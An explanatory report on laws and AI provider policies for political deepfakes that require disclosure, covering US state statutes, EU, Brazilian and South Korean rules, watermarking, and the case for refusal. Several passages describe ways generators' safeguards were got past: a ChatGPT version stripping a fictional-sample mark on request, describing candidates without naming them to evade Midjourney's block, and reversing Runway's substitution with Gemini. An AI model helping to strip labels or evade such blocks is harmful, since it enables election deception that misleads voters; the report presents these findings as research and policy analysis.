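# How generative models should handle requests for political media that legally requires disclosure

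## Which political media must carry a disclosure, and who must add it

Generative AI models can produce realistic images, voices and video of politicians, and many jurisdictions now require political media made this way to carry a disclosure. For example, a campaign consultant might ask a video model for a thirty-second clip of the opposing candidate standing at a lectern and promising to close the county hospital, in a speech the candidate never gave. The consultant could word the request the same way whether the clip is for an attack ad, a parody or a debate rehearsal. If the clip runs as an advertisement in the last weeks before an election, about half of the American states require a notice that it is artificial, a few forbid it with or without a notice, and most of the rest have no election rule covering it.

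The provider is the company that develops the model or offers it to the public. The consultant is the user, the person or organisation that asks for the media and usually publishes it. European Union law calls a professional user a deployer. The clip is a deepfake, meaning realistic synthetic or altered media that shows a person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The exact definition varies by statute. The request is a covered request if an applicable law would require the clip to carry an AI disclosure when someone publishes it.

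An AI disclosure can be a visible label, which is a notice that viewers see or hear, or a hidden mark, which is machine-readable evidence of AI origin stored in the file as metadata or a watermark. Sponsor disclosure, the "paid for by" line, is a separate duty that tells viewers who financed an advertisement, not how its images were made. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, noted in a November 2024 survey that the Federal Election Commission and many states already required disclaimers from campaigns, which helps explain why legislators chose disclosure for AI-generated media too.

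### The American laws at the November 2026 elections

Congress has set no standard for AI in election advertising. In *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* (September 2026), Shapanka, a lawyer at the firm Covington, writes that campaigns, their vendors and AI developers are working without federal rules or a consensus among the states. The one federal deepfake statute, the Take It Down Act, deals with intimate images published without consent.

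The usual count of states with election deepfake laws comes from the National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), the legislatures' own research body. Its June 2026 report counted 31, according to the policy scholar Stefani Langehennig in *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (Kansas Press Association, 2026). Twenty-eight of them required disclosure, and the other three, Maryland, Minnesota and Texas, prohibited certain deepfakes even when labelled. In August, Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* gave NCSL's count as 29 states with laws in effect, plus California and Hawaii, where courts had permanently enjoined the laws on free-speech grounds. These are the same 31 states, divided by whether officials could enforce the law. *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (Powers Gardner and Cleland,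 2026), published on election day, still gave 31.

Most other counts differ only because they are older. R Street counted 20 states in November 2024, 18 of which required disclosure. Kuckuk (2025), testifying to Vermont legislators for NCSL, counted 23 in April 2025, and Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019* reported 28 by January 2026. Louisiana, Maine, Maryland, Tennessee and Vermont enacted laws in the following months.

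The remaining differences between the counts come from definitions. Public Citizen's *Tracker*, a bill-by-bill list from the consumer advocacy group, shows enacted laws in 32 states besides Massachusetts, whose law lapsed in February 2025. The table of statutes in WashU Law's *Political Media* includes a New Jersey act that sets criminal penalties for producing or spreading deepfakes of any kind. Public Citizen does not count that act as an election law. *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, counts "more than 30" and adds laws that others leave out, in states such as Montana and Virginia, that give people something like a property right in their own face and voice, so a candidate can sue over an imitation. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also counts 31 but lists Oregon's law as an outright ban, a category in which NCSL places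 only three states.

Disclosure laws are harder to separate from bans than the totals suggest, and California is the best example. On 19 September 2026 the governor signed AB 502, which rewrites the section that the court had struck down. It took effect immediately to cover the 3 November election, and it is the only enactment after August in Public Citizen's list, last updated on 21 October. (Massachusetts and Ohio legislators introduced new bills in the autumn.) The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 502*, a bill-tracking page, says the law exempts communications that carry a disclosure, but the exemption in the enacted text below it is much narrower. A label excuses satire and candidates who publish false depictions of themselves. It does not excuse the consultant's clip of an opponent if the clip would matter to voters' decisions and the campaign distributes it knowingly and with malice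 in the last thirty days before the election. A defendant could argue that a prominent label stops any reasonable viewer from taking the clip for a real recording, so the clip does not meet the statute's definition of deceptive content, but nothing in the text guarantees that this argument would succeed. For attack ads, California's law now looks more like Maryland's than like those of the 28 disclosure states.

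California has other laws on the subject besides AB 502. The governor's signing announcement, *Governor Newsom signs new laws to protect California elections from Trump interference* (2026), also lists AB 686, which extends an older prohibition on deceptive candidate deepfakes to 2031. That prohibition does allow deepfakes that carry a disclosure. AB 2355, in force since January 2025, requires political committees to state in their advertisements: "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." Calling California's law "enjoined" was accurate in August, but only for one statute.

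On 16 September, a federal judge barred Montana from enforcing its disclosure law against Dan Bartel, a former state lawmaker, and his political action committee, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). The law still applies to other advertisers. The satirical site The Babylon Bee sued New Mexico in August over its disclosure requirement, according to The New York Sun's *Babylon Bee Sues New Mexico Over Law Requiring Disclosures on AI-Generated Satire*. Minnesota's ban remains in force. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court declined in February to suspend it, largely because the legislator who challenged it had waited 16 months to request the suspension. The ruling therefore gives little guidance on whether the ban is constitutional. X Corp.'s separate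 challenge was still pending in September, when the state's attorney general asked the judge to dismiss it, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*.

### What a typical statute contains

MultiState finds that the statutes usually cover only media realistic enough to convince a reasonable person that the depicted events took place. AB 502 covers audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or modified digitally so that it would falsely appear authentic, and it excludes minor changes such as brightness adjustments or the removal of background noise. The definition doesn't require the use of AI, so someone using conventional editing software can also break the law. It doesn't cover an obviously drawn cartoon, even if an image model generated it.

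The laws differ in whom and what they cover. AB 502 covers elected officials, election workers, ballots and voting machines as well as candidates. Louisiana's June 2026 law excludes candidates for federal office, so a fabricated video of a congressional candidate needs no AI warning there, while one of a candidate for the state legislature does. A second Louisiana law requires campaign calls that use AI to imitate a public figure's voice to disclose this at the start.

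Many statutes apply only for part of the year. Among states with such a limit, 90 days before an election is the most common choice, according to MultiState. Texas uses 30 days and Montana 60, while Colorado's rule begins 60 days before a primary and 90 days before a general election. Hawaii's law applied from February to November of every even-numbered year until a judge struck it down in January 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Maryland's ban applies year-round. Earlier drafts of California's AB 502, which CalMatters keeps on its legislative site, retained the old window of 120 days before an election, but legislators shortened it to 30 days late in the process. For false depictions of election officials and equipment, the final version also applies for 38 days after the election, while votes are counted and certified.

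Some states prescribe the notice in detail, and others require only a clear statement. Where California's AB 502 allows media on the condition that it carries a label, the label must read "This ____ has been manipulated", with "image", "audio" or "video" in the blank, in every language the media uses. On video, the words must stay on screen throughout, in Arial, at no less than 4 percent of the display's height or width, whichever is smaller. In audio, a speaker must read the notice at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes if the recording is longer than two minutes. For printed flyers the law requires at least 14-point type, so a label that complies on a phone screen would fail on a flyer.

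In addition to a visible disclosure, Colorado requires the file's metadata to contain the disclosure statement, the identity of the tool that made the deepfake, and the date and time of its creation. Wiley lists Washington as another state that requires labels in metadata. These election laws require the people behind the advertisement to add the metadata.

Most legislatures exempt satire and parody, bona fide news reporting, and platforms that carry other people's posts. News organisations often have to add a warning when they show a suspected fake. AB 502 exempts satire if a reasonable person would recognise it as satire or if it is labelled as such. It also exempts a broadcaster that airs a paid advertisement if federal law requires the broadcaster to air it or if the broadcaster has given the buyer the state's rules.

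Liability usually depends on the defendant's state of mind. Some states require proof of an intent to deceive, and others penalise a distributor who knew or should have known that the content was fabricated. In California the plaintiff must prove malice by clear and convincing evidence. The statute defines malice as knowledge that the content was false or reckless disregard for the truth.

R Street found in 2024 that states most often paired disclosure requirements with civil penalties, but several now allow prison sentences. In Louisiana, a person who omits the warning from an advertisement and damages a candidate's reputation or deceives voters faces a fine of up to $2,000, up to two years in prison, or both. Violating the state's rule on calls brings a civil fine of up to $2,500 the first time and $5,000 after that. Maryland's maximum penalty is a $5,000 fine and five years in prison.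 California's AB 502 relies on lawsuits instead, in which courts can order distribution to stop and award damages and legal fees. Wiley wrote in June that anyone in California could sue over a deepfake, but since September AB 502 has limited that right to the person depicted, candidates and committees in the race, and election officials.

### Whether any election statute binds the maker of the tool

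AB 502 does not, at least on its face, apply to the company whose software made the clip. It prohibits distributing deceptive content, removing a required disclosure, and knowingly republishing the content without one. A plaintiff can seek damages from whoever "distributed or republished" the material. The act has separate clauses for broadcasters, newspapers and websites, but none for the software company. It also rules out liability for an "interactive computer service", a term from federal internet law that covers social networks. Whether the term covers a hosted video model is unsettled. Even without that exemption, a plaintiff who sued the consultant's video provider would face an obstacle, because the provider gave a file to one customer and distributed nothing to voters.

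It is less certain who is liable in the other states. Wiley reports that in most of them the candidate can sue whoever paid for or sponsored the advertisement, and neither Wiley nor MultiState lists toolmakers among those liable. But Kuckuk told the Vermont legislators that state laws vary in who or what they govern, so one cannot assume that the thirty other statutes match California's on this point.

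Maryland's wording comes closest to covering generation itself. It prohibits anyone from knowingly or recklessly creating, using or spreading a deepfake to produce materially false information, with an aim such as influencing how someone votes. "Creating" certainly covers a consultant who generates such a clip but never posts it. To apply the prohibition to the model's provider, a prosecutor would have to show that the company itself acted knowingly or recklessly and with the required aim. That would be hard to show for an automated service answering millions of requests, though perhaps less so if the company had ignored repeated warnings about one customer.

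State laws can regulate toolmakers as well as the people who share media. Minnesota's election statute targets people who disseminate deepfakes, but another Minnesota law allows fines against technology companies that enable users to create nude images of real people. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a federal judge let the state enforce that law while a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, continues. Ahmed's *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) notes that California's AI Transparency Act requires digital labels in AI-generated images. That act is not an election law and applies to images of every kind.

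### The European Union, Brazil and South Korea

The EU also puts the duty to disclose a deepfake on the user. Under Article 50(4) of the AI Act, deployers who use an AI system to create a deepfake, by generating or manipulating images, audio or video, must disclose that the content is artificial. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Two months earlier, the Commission issued a voluntary code on how to comply, announced in *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026). A separate paragraph of Article 50 requires providers to mark their systems' output in machine-readable form.

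The European rule is broader than the American ones in several respects. It applies outside election periods and does not require proof of malice or of harm to a candidate. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes lifelike depictions of existing objects, places and events, so a fabricated riot outside a real polling station qualifies even if nobody in it is recognisable. Deployers must also disclose deepfakes in evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, but may do so in a way that does not spoil the work. However, the Act does not treat a person acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity as a deployer, so a supporter who makes a clip at home for fun may not have to disclose it, even though a consultant who made the same clip would.

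The EU's regulation on political advertising, Regulation 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025 and deals mainly with sponsor disclosure. A political advertisement must carry a statement that it is one, the name of its sponsor, and the election or referendum it relates to. Anyone who targets an advertisement at particular groups must also disclose whether an AI system helped to target or deliver it. The regulation does not require a notice that AI made the pictures, so a campaign that publishes the consultant's clip in the EU must comply separately with the regulation and Article 50(4).

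Brazil combines a disclosure rule with a ban. In February 2024 its Superior Electoral Court, which writes binding rules for campaigns, amended Resolution 23.610. Article 9-B requires whoever is responsible for electoral propaganda containing AI-generated synthetic media to state, explicitly and prominently, that the content is fabricated or manipulated, and to name the technology used. Article 9-C forbids synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the image or voice of a living, dead or fictitious person to harm or favour a candidacy, even if the person depicted consents. Under these rules, an AI-generated landscape in a campaign film needs a label, but the hospital speech would be banned even with one.

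Article 82-8 of South Korea's Public Official Election Act, which the National Assembly added in December 2023, forbids anyone to use realistic AI-made sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before an election. Before that period, the same material is lawful if it carries a clear notice that it is artificial. The article lists producing and editing as well as distributing, screening and posting, so it covers creation, as Maryland's law does. But it applies only to campaigning, which the consultant is doing and the provider ordinarily is not.

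### The publisher's duty and the provider's position

In these legal systems, the duty to tell viewers falls on the people who publish the media or make it for a campaign. This is sensible because whether the law requires a label, and which one, depends on where, when and in what format the clip will run. The consultant knows these details or will decide them later, while the provider sees only the prompt.

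Every such clip has to pass through the provider, which can decline to make it, write a label into the picture or embed a hidden mark. The provider also already knows which tool made the file and when, the facts that Colorado law calls for in the metadata. Once the file has left, a campaign can crop it, re-encode it or publish it without a label. Langehennig reports that by early September 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which monitors American political advertising, had identified at least 164 political ads of the 2026 cycle made or enhanced with AI, and that about seven in ten carried no AI disclosure. The count includes uses that no statute covers, so it does not measure lawbreaking. Still, a provider that hands over an unmarked clip cannot assume that someone will label it later, and in most places election law leaves the provider to decide what to do about that.

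## What the main providers' rules say

The rules in providers' written policies that bear on a covered request forbid deceiving people, forbid campaigning, or deal with disclosure. These rules often give different results for the same request. Suppose the consultant asks for a photorealistic picture of a crowded waiting room instead of the hospital speech, for an advertisement that promises more nurses. The picture attributes no words to anyone, so a rule against impersonation does not apply. California's AB 2355 would probably still require the committee to state that AI generated the picture. A provider that forbids campaign use, as Midjourney does, prohibits the picture even if the campaign labels it clearly.

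### Rules against campaigning

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, addresses campaigning in three texts. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version effective from 20 November, prohibit "political campaigning" in the same line as lobbying, election interference and "demobilization" (attempts to discourage people from voting). The line sets no minimum scale. A printout of the policies from November 2025 has the same wording.

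OpenAI's election statement, *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), is narrower. As updated on 20 October, it prohibits using the company's products to create or distribute "scaled campaign messaging, including images and video" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It allows campaigns "responsible, human-directed work", such as internal briefings, planning, translation and compliance. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Tech Policy Press, June 2026), the policy analyst Tim Bernard contrasted the statement with a formal policy that banned any use for political campaigning.

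Bernard is right about the policy's own words, but the phrase "political campaigning" in the policy now links to a definition. According to OpenAI's help article *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, the term covers generating or distributing scaled campaign messaging that advocates, directly or by implication, for or against someone or something on the ballot. Under that definition, the policy and the election statement prohibit the same thing, and a campaign that plans its events with ChatGPT breaks neither. A reader who doesn't follow the link would still think that OpenAI bans all campaign use.

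The definition does not settle whether the waiting-room picture is allowed, because OpenAI never says how much messaging counts as "scaled". The help article suggests that campaigns ask whether they are building a workflow that creates or adapts scaled messaging or automates its distribution. One picture, made by one person and sent to a printer, doesn't look like such a workflow, even if a million voters see it. But the article's examples of prohibited uses include creating posts and personalising ads. Its examples of permitted uses all either stay inside the campaign or reach voters through a human speaker, so none is a finished image or video for voters, though the list is only illustrative. A cautious campaign would therefore not make advertisements with OpenAI's tools, although a bolder one could argue that a single poster is not scaled messaging.

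The article makes no exception for scaled messaging that carries a disclosure, and it prohibits individualised campaign messages even if a person reviews each one before it goes out. The restriction applies to all users, including supporters with no tie to a campaign. OpenAI says the purpose is to give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI, which is a different aim from making sure viewers know what they are looking at.

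OpenAI has objected to political use at scale for years, though not always in its formal rules. *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, a post on the company's user forum, quotes Kim Malfacini of its trust and safety team, who told *The New York Times* that campaigns could use the tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow". In its plan for the 2024 elections, OpenAI barred people from building applications for campaigning and lobbying until it knew more about how well its tools could personalise persuasion.

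Midjourney, which makes images and short videos, has a simpler rule. Its *Community Guidelines* forbid users to make images for a political campaign or in an attempt to sway an election, with no threshold of scale and no exception for labelled images. Read literally, the ban applies to obvious cartoons as well as deepfakes, so it prohibits much that no disclosure statute covers. The wording mentions only images, but the guidelines apply to all content on the service, and Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover videos too. ConductAtlas' archive page *Midjourney Community Guidelines* shows the ban in the version captured on 11 September 2026 and had recorded no later change by 21 October.

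ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, may have loosened its rule on political campaigning. Its *An update on our preparation for elections* (2024) prohibited campaigning of any kind, including asking for votes or donations. Its post for this year's elections, *Strengthening and protecting elections*, describes several safeguards but does not repeat that ban. The company's *Prohibited Use Policy* (2026), updated on 9 October, reserves the right to restrict risky uses or require prior approval for them, even if the policy does not expressly address them, so a campaign that wants a synthetic narrator would be wise to ask first.

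The general policies of Google, xAI, Adobe and the video company Runway contain no ban on campaign use.

### Rules against deception and the use of a likeness

All of these companies forbid deception in some form, and the unlabelled hospital clip would break most of their rules. They differ on whether a label would make the clip acceptable.

Google's wording comes closest to allowing impersonation that is labelled. Its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) prohibits impersonating a person "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", so the same clip of the opponent could break the rule without a notice and comply with one. Google doesn't specify what form the notice must take. A caption that lasts one second might therefore satisfy the policy and still fail California's AB 502, which requires the words to stay on screen throughout. A label may not be enough for Google either.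 Its help page about enforcement, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, gives "using someone's image without their consent" as an example of misuse, and a political opponent is unlikely to consent. *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026), published in September by the company's head of trust and safety, announces further limits on misleading election images but does not describe them.

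OpenAI's usage policies prohibit using someone's likeness without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". A prominent label might remove the confusion, but the policies don't specify whether it would. OpenAI's help article on campaigning also prohibits "deceptive synthetic media" and fake endorsements.

In 2024, OpenAI's DALL·E image model declined requests to depict real people, including candidates. By July 2025, according to OpenAI's *Creating images and videos in line with our policies* (2025), its newer model could often draw public figures from a text prompt, and those who objected could fill in an opt-out form. Editing an existing photograph of a real person still required that person's explicit consent. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*, OpenAI's head of model behaviour explained that the company did not want to decide who was "important enough" to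 deserve protection. Since October 2026, OpenAI has turned requests for scenes of election interference into cartoon-like illustrations.

Runway's *Usage Policy* (2026) prohibits the "use of an image, video, or audio of another person without their permission", and a label does not satisfy that rule. The policy also prohibits impersonation and deliberately misleading others. Read literally, the permission rule forbids a comedian's clearly labelled parody of a senator, which most election statutes exempt.

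ElevenLabs uses a technical block as well as a written rule. Its "No Go Voices" system screens recordings users upload for cloning and is designed to stop them from copying the voices of candidates and public officials. The company's election post mentions no exception for candidates who want to clone their own voice, for example to address voters in a language they don't speak.

Bernard wrote in June that xAI had no clear election policies. Its current rules, now published under the company name SpaceXSI, still have no section on elections. However, SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), in force since 14 August, prohibits deceptively impersonating a real person, portraying someone "in a false light" and fabricating endorsements or evidence. The hospital clip would break at least two of these clauses.

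Other companies tie their rules to harm. Midjourney forbids imagery of real people that could be used to harass, defame or otherwise harm them. Adobe's *Generative AI User Guidelines* (2026) prohibit impersonation and deceptive content "that could lead to real-world harm". The guidelines do not mention politicians, although ZDNET's *What are Content Credentials* reported in 2024 that Adobe had taken steps to stop its Firefly model from generating political figures. Luma AI, another video company, is unusual in naming political figures directly. Its *Content Policy* lists impersonating them under disinformation and election interference.

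### Labels, marks and what the user must disclose

Providers' practices on hidden marks are more alike, partly because California now requires the marks. The state's AI Transparency Act has applied since 2 August 2026 to generators that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. According to a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), their providers must embed a hidden mark in every image, video and audio file they generate. The mark must identify the file, the system and its version, and the date. Providers must also offer a free tool that detects their own output. Penalties are $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

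For visible labels, the act only requires the provider to offer one, and the user decides whether to include it. A provider can therefore comply with the act and still deliver the hospital clip with nothing on screen to show that it is artificial. In August the state senate was considering SB 1000, a bill that would remove the duty to offer a visible label and extend the act to generators of any size.

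OpenAI's practice follows the same division. According to its help page on provenance, OpenAI's images carry both Content Credentials, signed metadata in the open C2PA format, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google. Its audio carries only SynthID. Users who want a visible label have to ask for one in the prompt, and OpenAI suggests the words "Include a visible OpenAI watermark in the image." That prompt would produce OpenAI's mark, not the sentence that AB 502 prescribes.

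OpenAI went further with Sora, its video generator. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* stated that every Sora video included visible and invisible signals. The company closed the Sora app on 26 April 2026 and scheduled developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

Google puts SynthID in the media its models generate, and Gemini's images also carry C2PA metadata, according to *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* by IPTC, a standards body for news media. Meta AI uses a simpler metadata field that IPTC defined. ElevenLabs recently began adding SynthID to its audio. Adobe's software for large organisations always adds C2PA metadata, but customers choose whether to add a visible watermark, according to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*. Midjourney added a "Content Authenticity" section to its documentation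 in mid-August, about two weeks after California's act took effect, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). Midjourney's guidelines do not mention labels or marks.

The policies require less of users. Adobe and xAI forbid them to remove provenance data. Midjourney forbids intentionally misleading recipients about an image's "nature or source", and Google forbids deceptive claims that a human alone made something. OpenAI prohibits deception about the origin of AI-generated content, and its 2025 guidance also prohibited taking steps to hide the use of AI. Most of these rules forbid lying about AI without requiring anyone to mention it. A campaign that posts an AI-generated image of a waiting room without comment has made no claim about its origin, so it may not have broken any of these rules. xAI goes furthest by also prohibiting "not being transparent regarding your use of AI",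 which could well amount to a duty to disclose in a political advertisement.

The usage policies of OpenAI, Google, Midjourney, xAI, Adobe and Runway do not name any election disclosure law. Some of them cover such laws indirectly by requiring users to obey the law. xAI prohibits distributing content that is illegal "in the relevant jurisdiction", so distributing an advertisement that unlawfully omits Louisiana's warning also breaches xAI's terms. But users can't learn from this clause that Louisiana requires a warning. OpenAI's provenance page is more explicit about who carries the duty, describing marks as a way for customers and developers "to meet their own transparency obligations".

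Google and Meta have more specific disclosure rules for the advertising they sell. Google requires political advertisers to disclose synthetic or digitally altered content, and Bernard reports that Meta's 2026 election statement covers labelling AI in advertisements. These rules apply to the advertiser, whichever tool made the ad. Google's rule does not require disclosure from a campaign that generates an ad with Google's video model and runs it on local television.

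### Meta, Microsoft and open-weight models

Meta's election statement gives no information about safeguards in its own generators, according to Bernard. In June, he found no updated election commitments from Microsoft. Before the 2024 elections, Microsoft worked with Adobe on a Content Credentials tool for campaigns, Quartz reported. Anthropic has election rules but had no image, audio or video model in June. Its Claude models can now produce image files and sign them with Content Credentials, according to PhotoWorkout's *Anthropic Now Watermarks Claude’s Text and Signs Its Images*.

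Written rules have much less effect when the provider publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run the model on their own computer. The provider then never sees the prompts and has no account to suspend. Stability AI and its research partners released the original Stable Diffusion, an image model, in 2022 under the CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence. The licence forbids using the model to break the law or to spread verifiably false information to harm others. It has no clause on elections and does not require labels.

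California's act addresses such models through rules on licences and download sites. A covered provider that licenses its system must require the licensee to keep the hidden mark working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the licensee has disabled it. From January 2027, hosting platforms may not knowingly offer a generator that lacks the mark. According to the National Law Review, these platforms include websites where Californians can download model weights. Neither rule affects copies that people have already downloaded.

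### The rules side by side

The table compares the rules as they stood in late 2026, except where it gives an earlier date. "Not stated" means the policies and election statements discussed above do not cover the point.

| Provider | Campaign use | Depiction of real politicians | Visible label | Hidden marks applied | What the user must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Scaled messaging banned; internal and other human-directed work allowed | Banned without consent if it could confuse authenticity | Optional, on request | C2PA and SynthID on images; SynthID on audio | No general duty; must not deceive about AI origin |
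| Google | No ban | Impersonation banned if undisclosed and meant to deceive | Not stated | SynthID; C2PA on Gemini images | Impersonation; synthetic content in political ads bought from Google |
| Midjourney | Banned | Banned if it could harass, defame or harm | Not stated | Not stated | No general duty; must not mislead about nature or source |
| xAI | No ban | Deceptive impersonation and false light banned | Not stated | Not stated; removing marks banned | Must be transparent about AI use |
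| Meta | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | IPTC metadata on Meta AI images | AI use in ads on its platforms |
| Microsoft | No 2026 statement as of June | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Adobe | No ban | Impersonation and harmful deception banned | Optional in enterprise tools | C2PA; removal banned | No general duty |
| ElevenLabs | Banned in 2024; ban not repeated in 2026 post | Cloning of candidates' and officials' voices blocked | Not stated | SynthID on audio, recently introduced | Not stated |
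| Runway | No ban | Banned without permission | Not stated | Not stated | No general duty; must not deliberately mislead |
| Stable Diffusion (2022 licence) | No ban | Harmful falsehoods banned | None required | None required | None |

Midjourney's rules come closest to a refusal of covered requests, since nearly all political media that needs a disclosure is made to influence an election. Runway's rules also amount to refusal when the media shows a real politician who has not agreed to it, but they would allow the waiting-room picture. Adobe comes closest to having the generator add the disclosure, though the mark it adds automatically is hidden and voters won't notice it. xAI largely leaves compliance to the user, as does Stable Diffusion's licence. Meta and Microsoft have published too little about their own generators to be placed with confidence, but nothing in their election statements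 relieves the user of the duty to disclose.

The other providers combine these approaches. Google marks the file and leaves the visible notice to the user, but prohibits impersonating anyone without one. ElevenLabs blocks candidates' voices and marks the rest of its audio. OpenAI uses all three approaches. It prohibits large-scale campaign messaging, embeds hidden marks in its images and audio, and leaves users to request a visible label.

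A model may also produce images that the provider's written rules ban. Midjourney warns users that a prompt may break its rules even if its filters allow it, so the consultant might still get the waiting-room picture there, against the guidelines and without a label.

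## The case for refusing

People who want generators to refuse covered requests point out that the provider loses control of the file after delivering it. If the provider declines to make the hospital clip, the outcome doesn't depend on whether the consultant keeps the label.

### Why a label may not be enough

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that campaigns against online hate and disinformation, argued in March 2024 that limiting the creation of false images is crucial to curbing their spread. It asked AI companies to prevent users from generating deceptive images, audio or video about candidates and elections, and did not propose labels as an alternative. One of its examples shows how an image can become separated from its disclosure. An AI-generated picture of Donald Trump at a cookout apparently first appeared on X in an account that identified itself as a parody only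 in its profile. Other accounts then posted the picture. X users attached fact-checks to one post, but posts without them drew up to 369,500 views.

A notice inside the picture survives reposting, but users can remove it, sometimes with the tool that made it. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, describes tests by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. One version of ChatGPT declined to produce a fake Homeland Security memo, offered one marked "FICTIONAL/SAMPLE" instead, and refused to remove the mark. A faster version removed it when asked. OpenAI has since fixed this, but users can still remove the mark with ordinary editing software.

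Many campaigns also choose not to disclose. Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project had counted more than 220 AI ads by mid-October, and that most still didn't tell voters they used AI. Even a label that stays in place may not undo the picture's impression, since some experiments have found that labelled deepfakes still influence viewers.

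The legal argument for refusal is even stronger. Some places, such as Brazil and Maryland, ban the hospital clip even if it is labeled, so a provider that labels and delivers it may be helping the user break the law. If the provider can't tell where the clip will run, refusing is the only response that is safe everywhere. OpenAI supports a federal bill, S. 1213, that would ban knowingly distributing materially deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates, so labels could become insufficient in more places.

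The provider can suspend the consultant's account afterward, but it can't recall the clip. In May 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly pushed down the stock market before officials confirmed that nothing had happened. A false clip released on the last weekend of a campaign leaves little time for a correction to reach voters.

These arguments are much weaker for the picture of the crowded waiting room. It shows no real person, the bans on candidate deepfakes don't cover it, and a voter who misses the label learns nothing false about the opponent. The case is best understood as one for refusing realistic fabrications of what real people did or of what happened at the polls, not everything that needs a label. Ahmed likewise concludes only that an outright refusal is perhaps the best answer "in certain cases".

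### Forms of refusal

The simplest way to refuse is to block names. In March 2024 Midjourney stopped users from generating images of Joe Biden and Donald Trump, as O'Brien reported in *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (2024). When Associated Press journalists asked for an image of the two men shaking hands at the beach, they got a warning about a banned prompt, and a second attempt triggered an "abuse alert". Midjourney's chief executive, David Holz, called the measure temporary and said he didn't want to spend all his time policing political speech. Nover, in *Midjourney quiets down politics*, thought the company was taking the easy way out.

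A name block spares the company from judging which pictures deceive, but it also stops harmless ones, such as the pictures of Biden eating ice cream that Midjourney's users had been able to make until days earlier. The block also fails when users describe a politician without naming him. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories II* (2024) reports that Midjourney still made misleading images of Biden and Trump in half of the group's tests after it had promised to block them. A company can easily list the presidential candidates but would struggle to list everyone running for county or state office, so the consultant's opponent is probably not on the list.

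Providers can instead use classifiers, programs that estimate whether a prompt breaks the rules. A classifier can take the whole scene into account, so it can in principle distinguish a handshake from an arrest. The provider can run a second classifier on the finished picture, in case an innocent-looking prompt has produced something that breaks the rules. When a classifier blocks a request, users usually learn little about why. In 2024 Stability AI's error message told users that its moderation system had flagged the request and that they would not have to pay for it. A campaign can't tell from such a message whether the problem was the candidate's name, the scene or the missing disclosure.

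A provider can also rewrite the prompt and generate something milder. Greene, Norton and Shapiro (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election*, found that OpenAI did this to DALL·E 3 requests. A prompt for a photograph of Tim Walz on the campaign trail became a prompt for a "Caucasian male politician" doing the same thing. Developers could read the revised prompt in the response but could not turn the rewriting off. Every prompt in the study named a politician, but only 1% still did after rewriting, and most of those used "Vance" as a first name. The prompts otherwise changed little. Their weekly average on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical, never fell below 0.92.

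Altering the scene is less reliable than removing the name. When the Brennan Center asked Runway for an image of someone tampering with mail ballots, Runway replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The researchers then uploaded the image to Gemini, which restored the ballots at their request. Ahmed concludes that a substitution anyone can reverse is a weak barrier. Such substitutions may also confuse honest users, who can't tell whether the tool misunderstood them or refused.

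Some companies have refused political images only around an election. In the last two weeks before the 2024 vote, Stability AI began blocking most prompts about the politicians in the Princeton study by Greene and colleagues, without clearly changing its published policy. It stopped two weeks after the vote. A short block inconveniences other users less, but a campaign can avoid it by making its images in September, when many disclosure laws already apply.

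### OpenAI's stylised images

On 20 October 2026 OpenAI announced an alternative to either refusing a picture or delivering a realistic one. If a requested image would depict election interference or might discourage people from voting, the user now gets a cartoon-like illustration instead of a photorealistic image. OpenAI says this makes viewers less likely to mistake an imagined scene for documentary evidence and leaves users room for illustration and social commentary. The rules against interfering in elections and discouraging voters still apply to the cartoons.

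Stylisation has an advantage over a label because it shows across the whole picture that it is not a photograph, so nobody can crop it out. Most American statutes also don't cover an obvious cartoon of someone stuffing a ballot box, because it isn't realistic enough. An editorial cartoonist can use the cartoon as it is, but someone who wants fake evidence of fraud would first have to make it look real. That may be easy, since they could ask another company's model for a photograph of the same scene, much as the Brennan researchers had Gemini restore the ballots.

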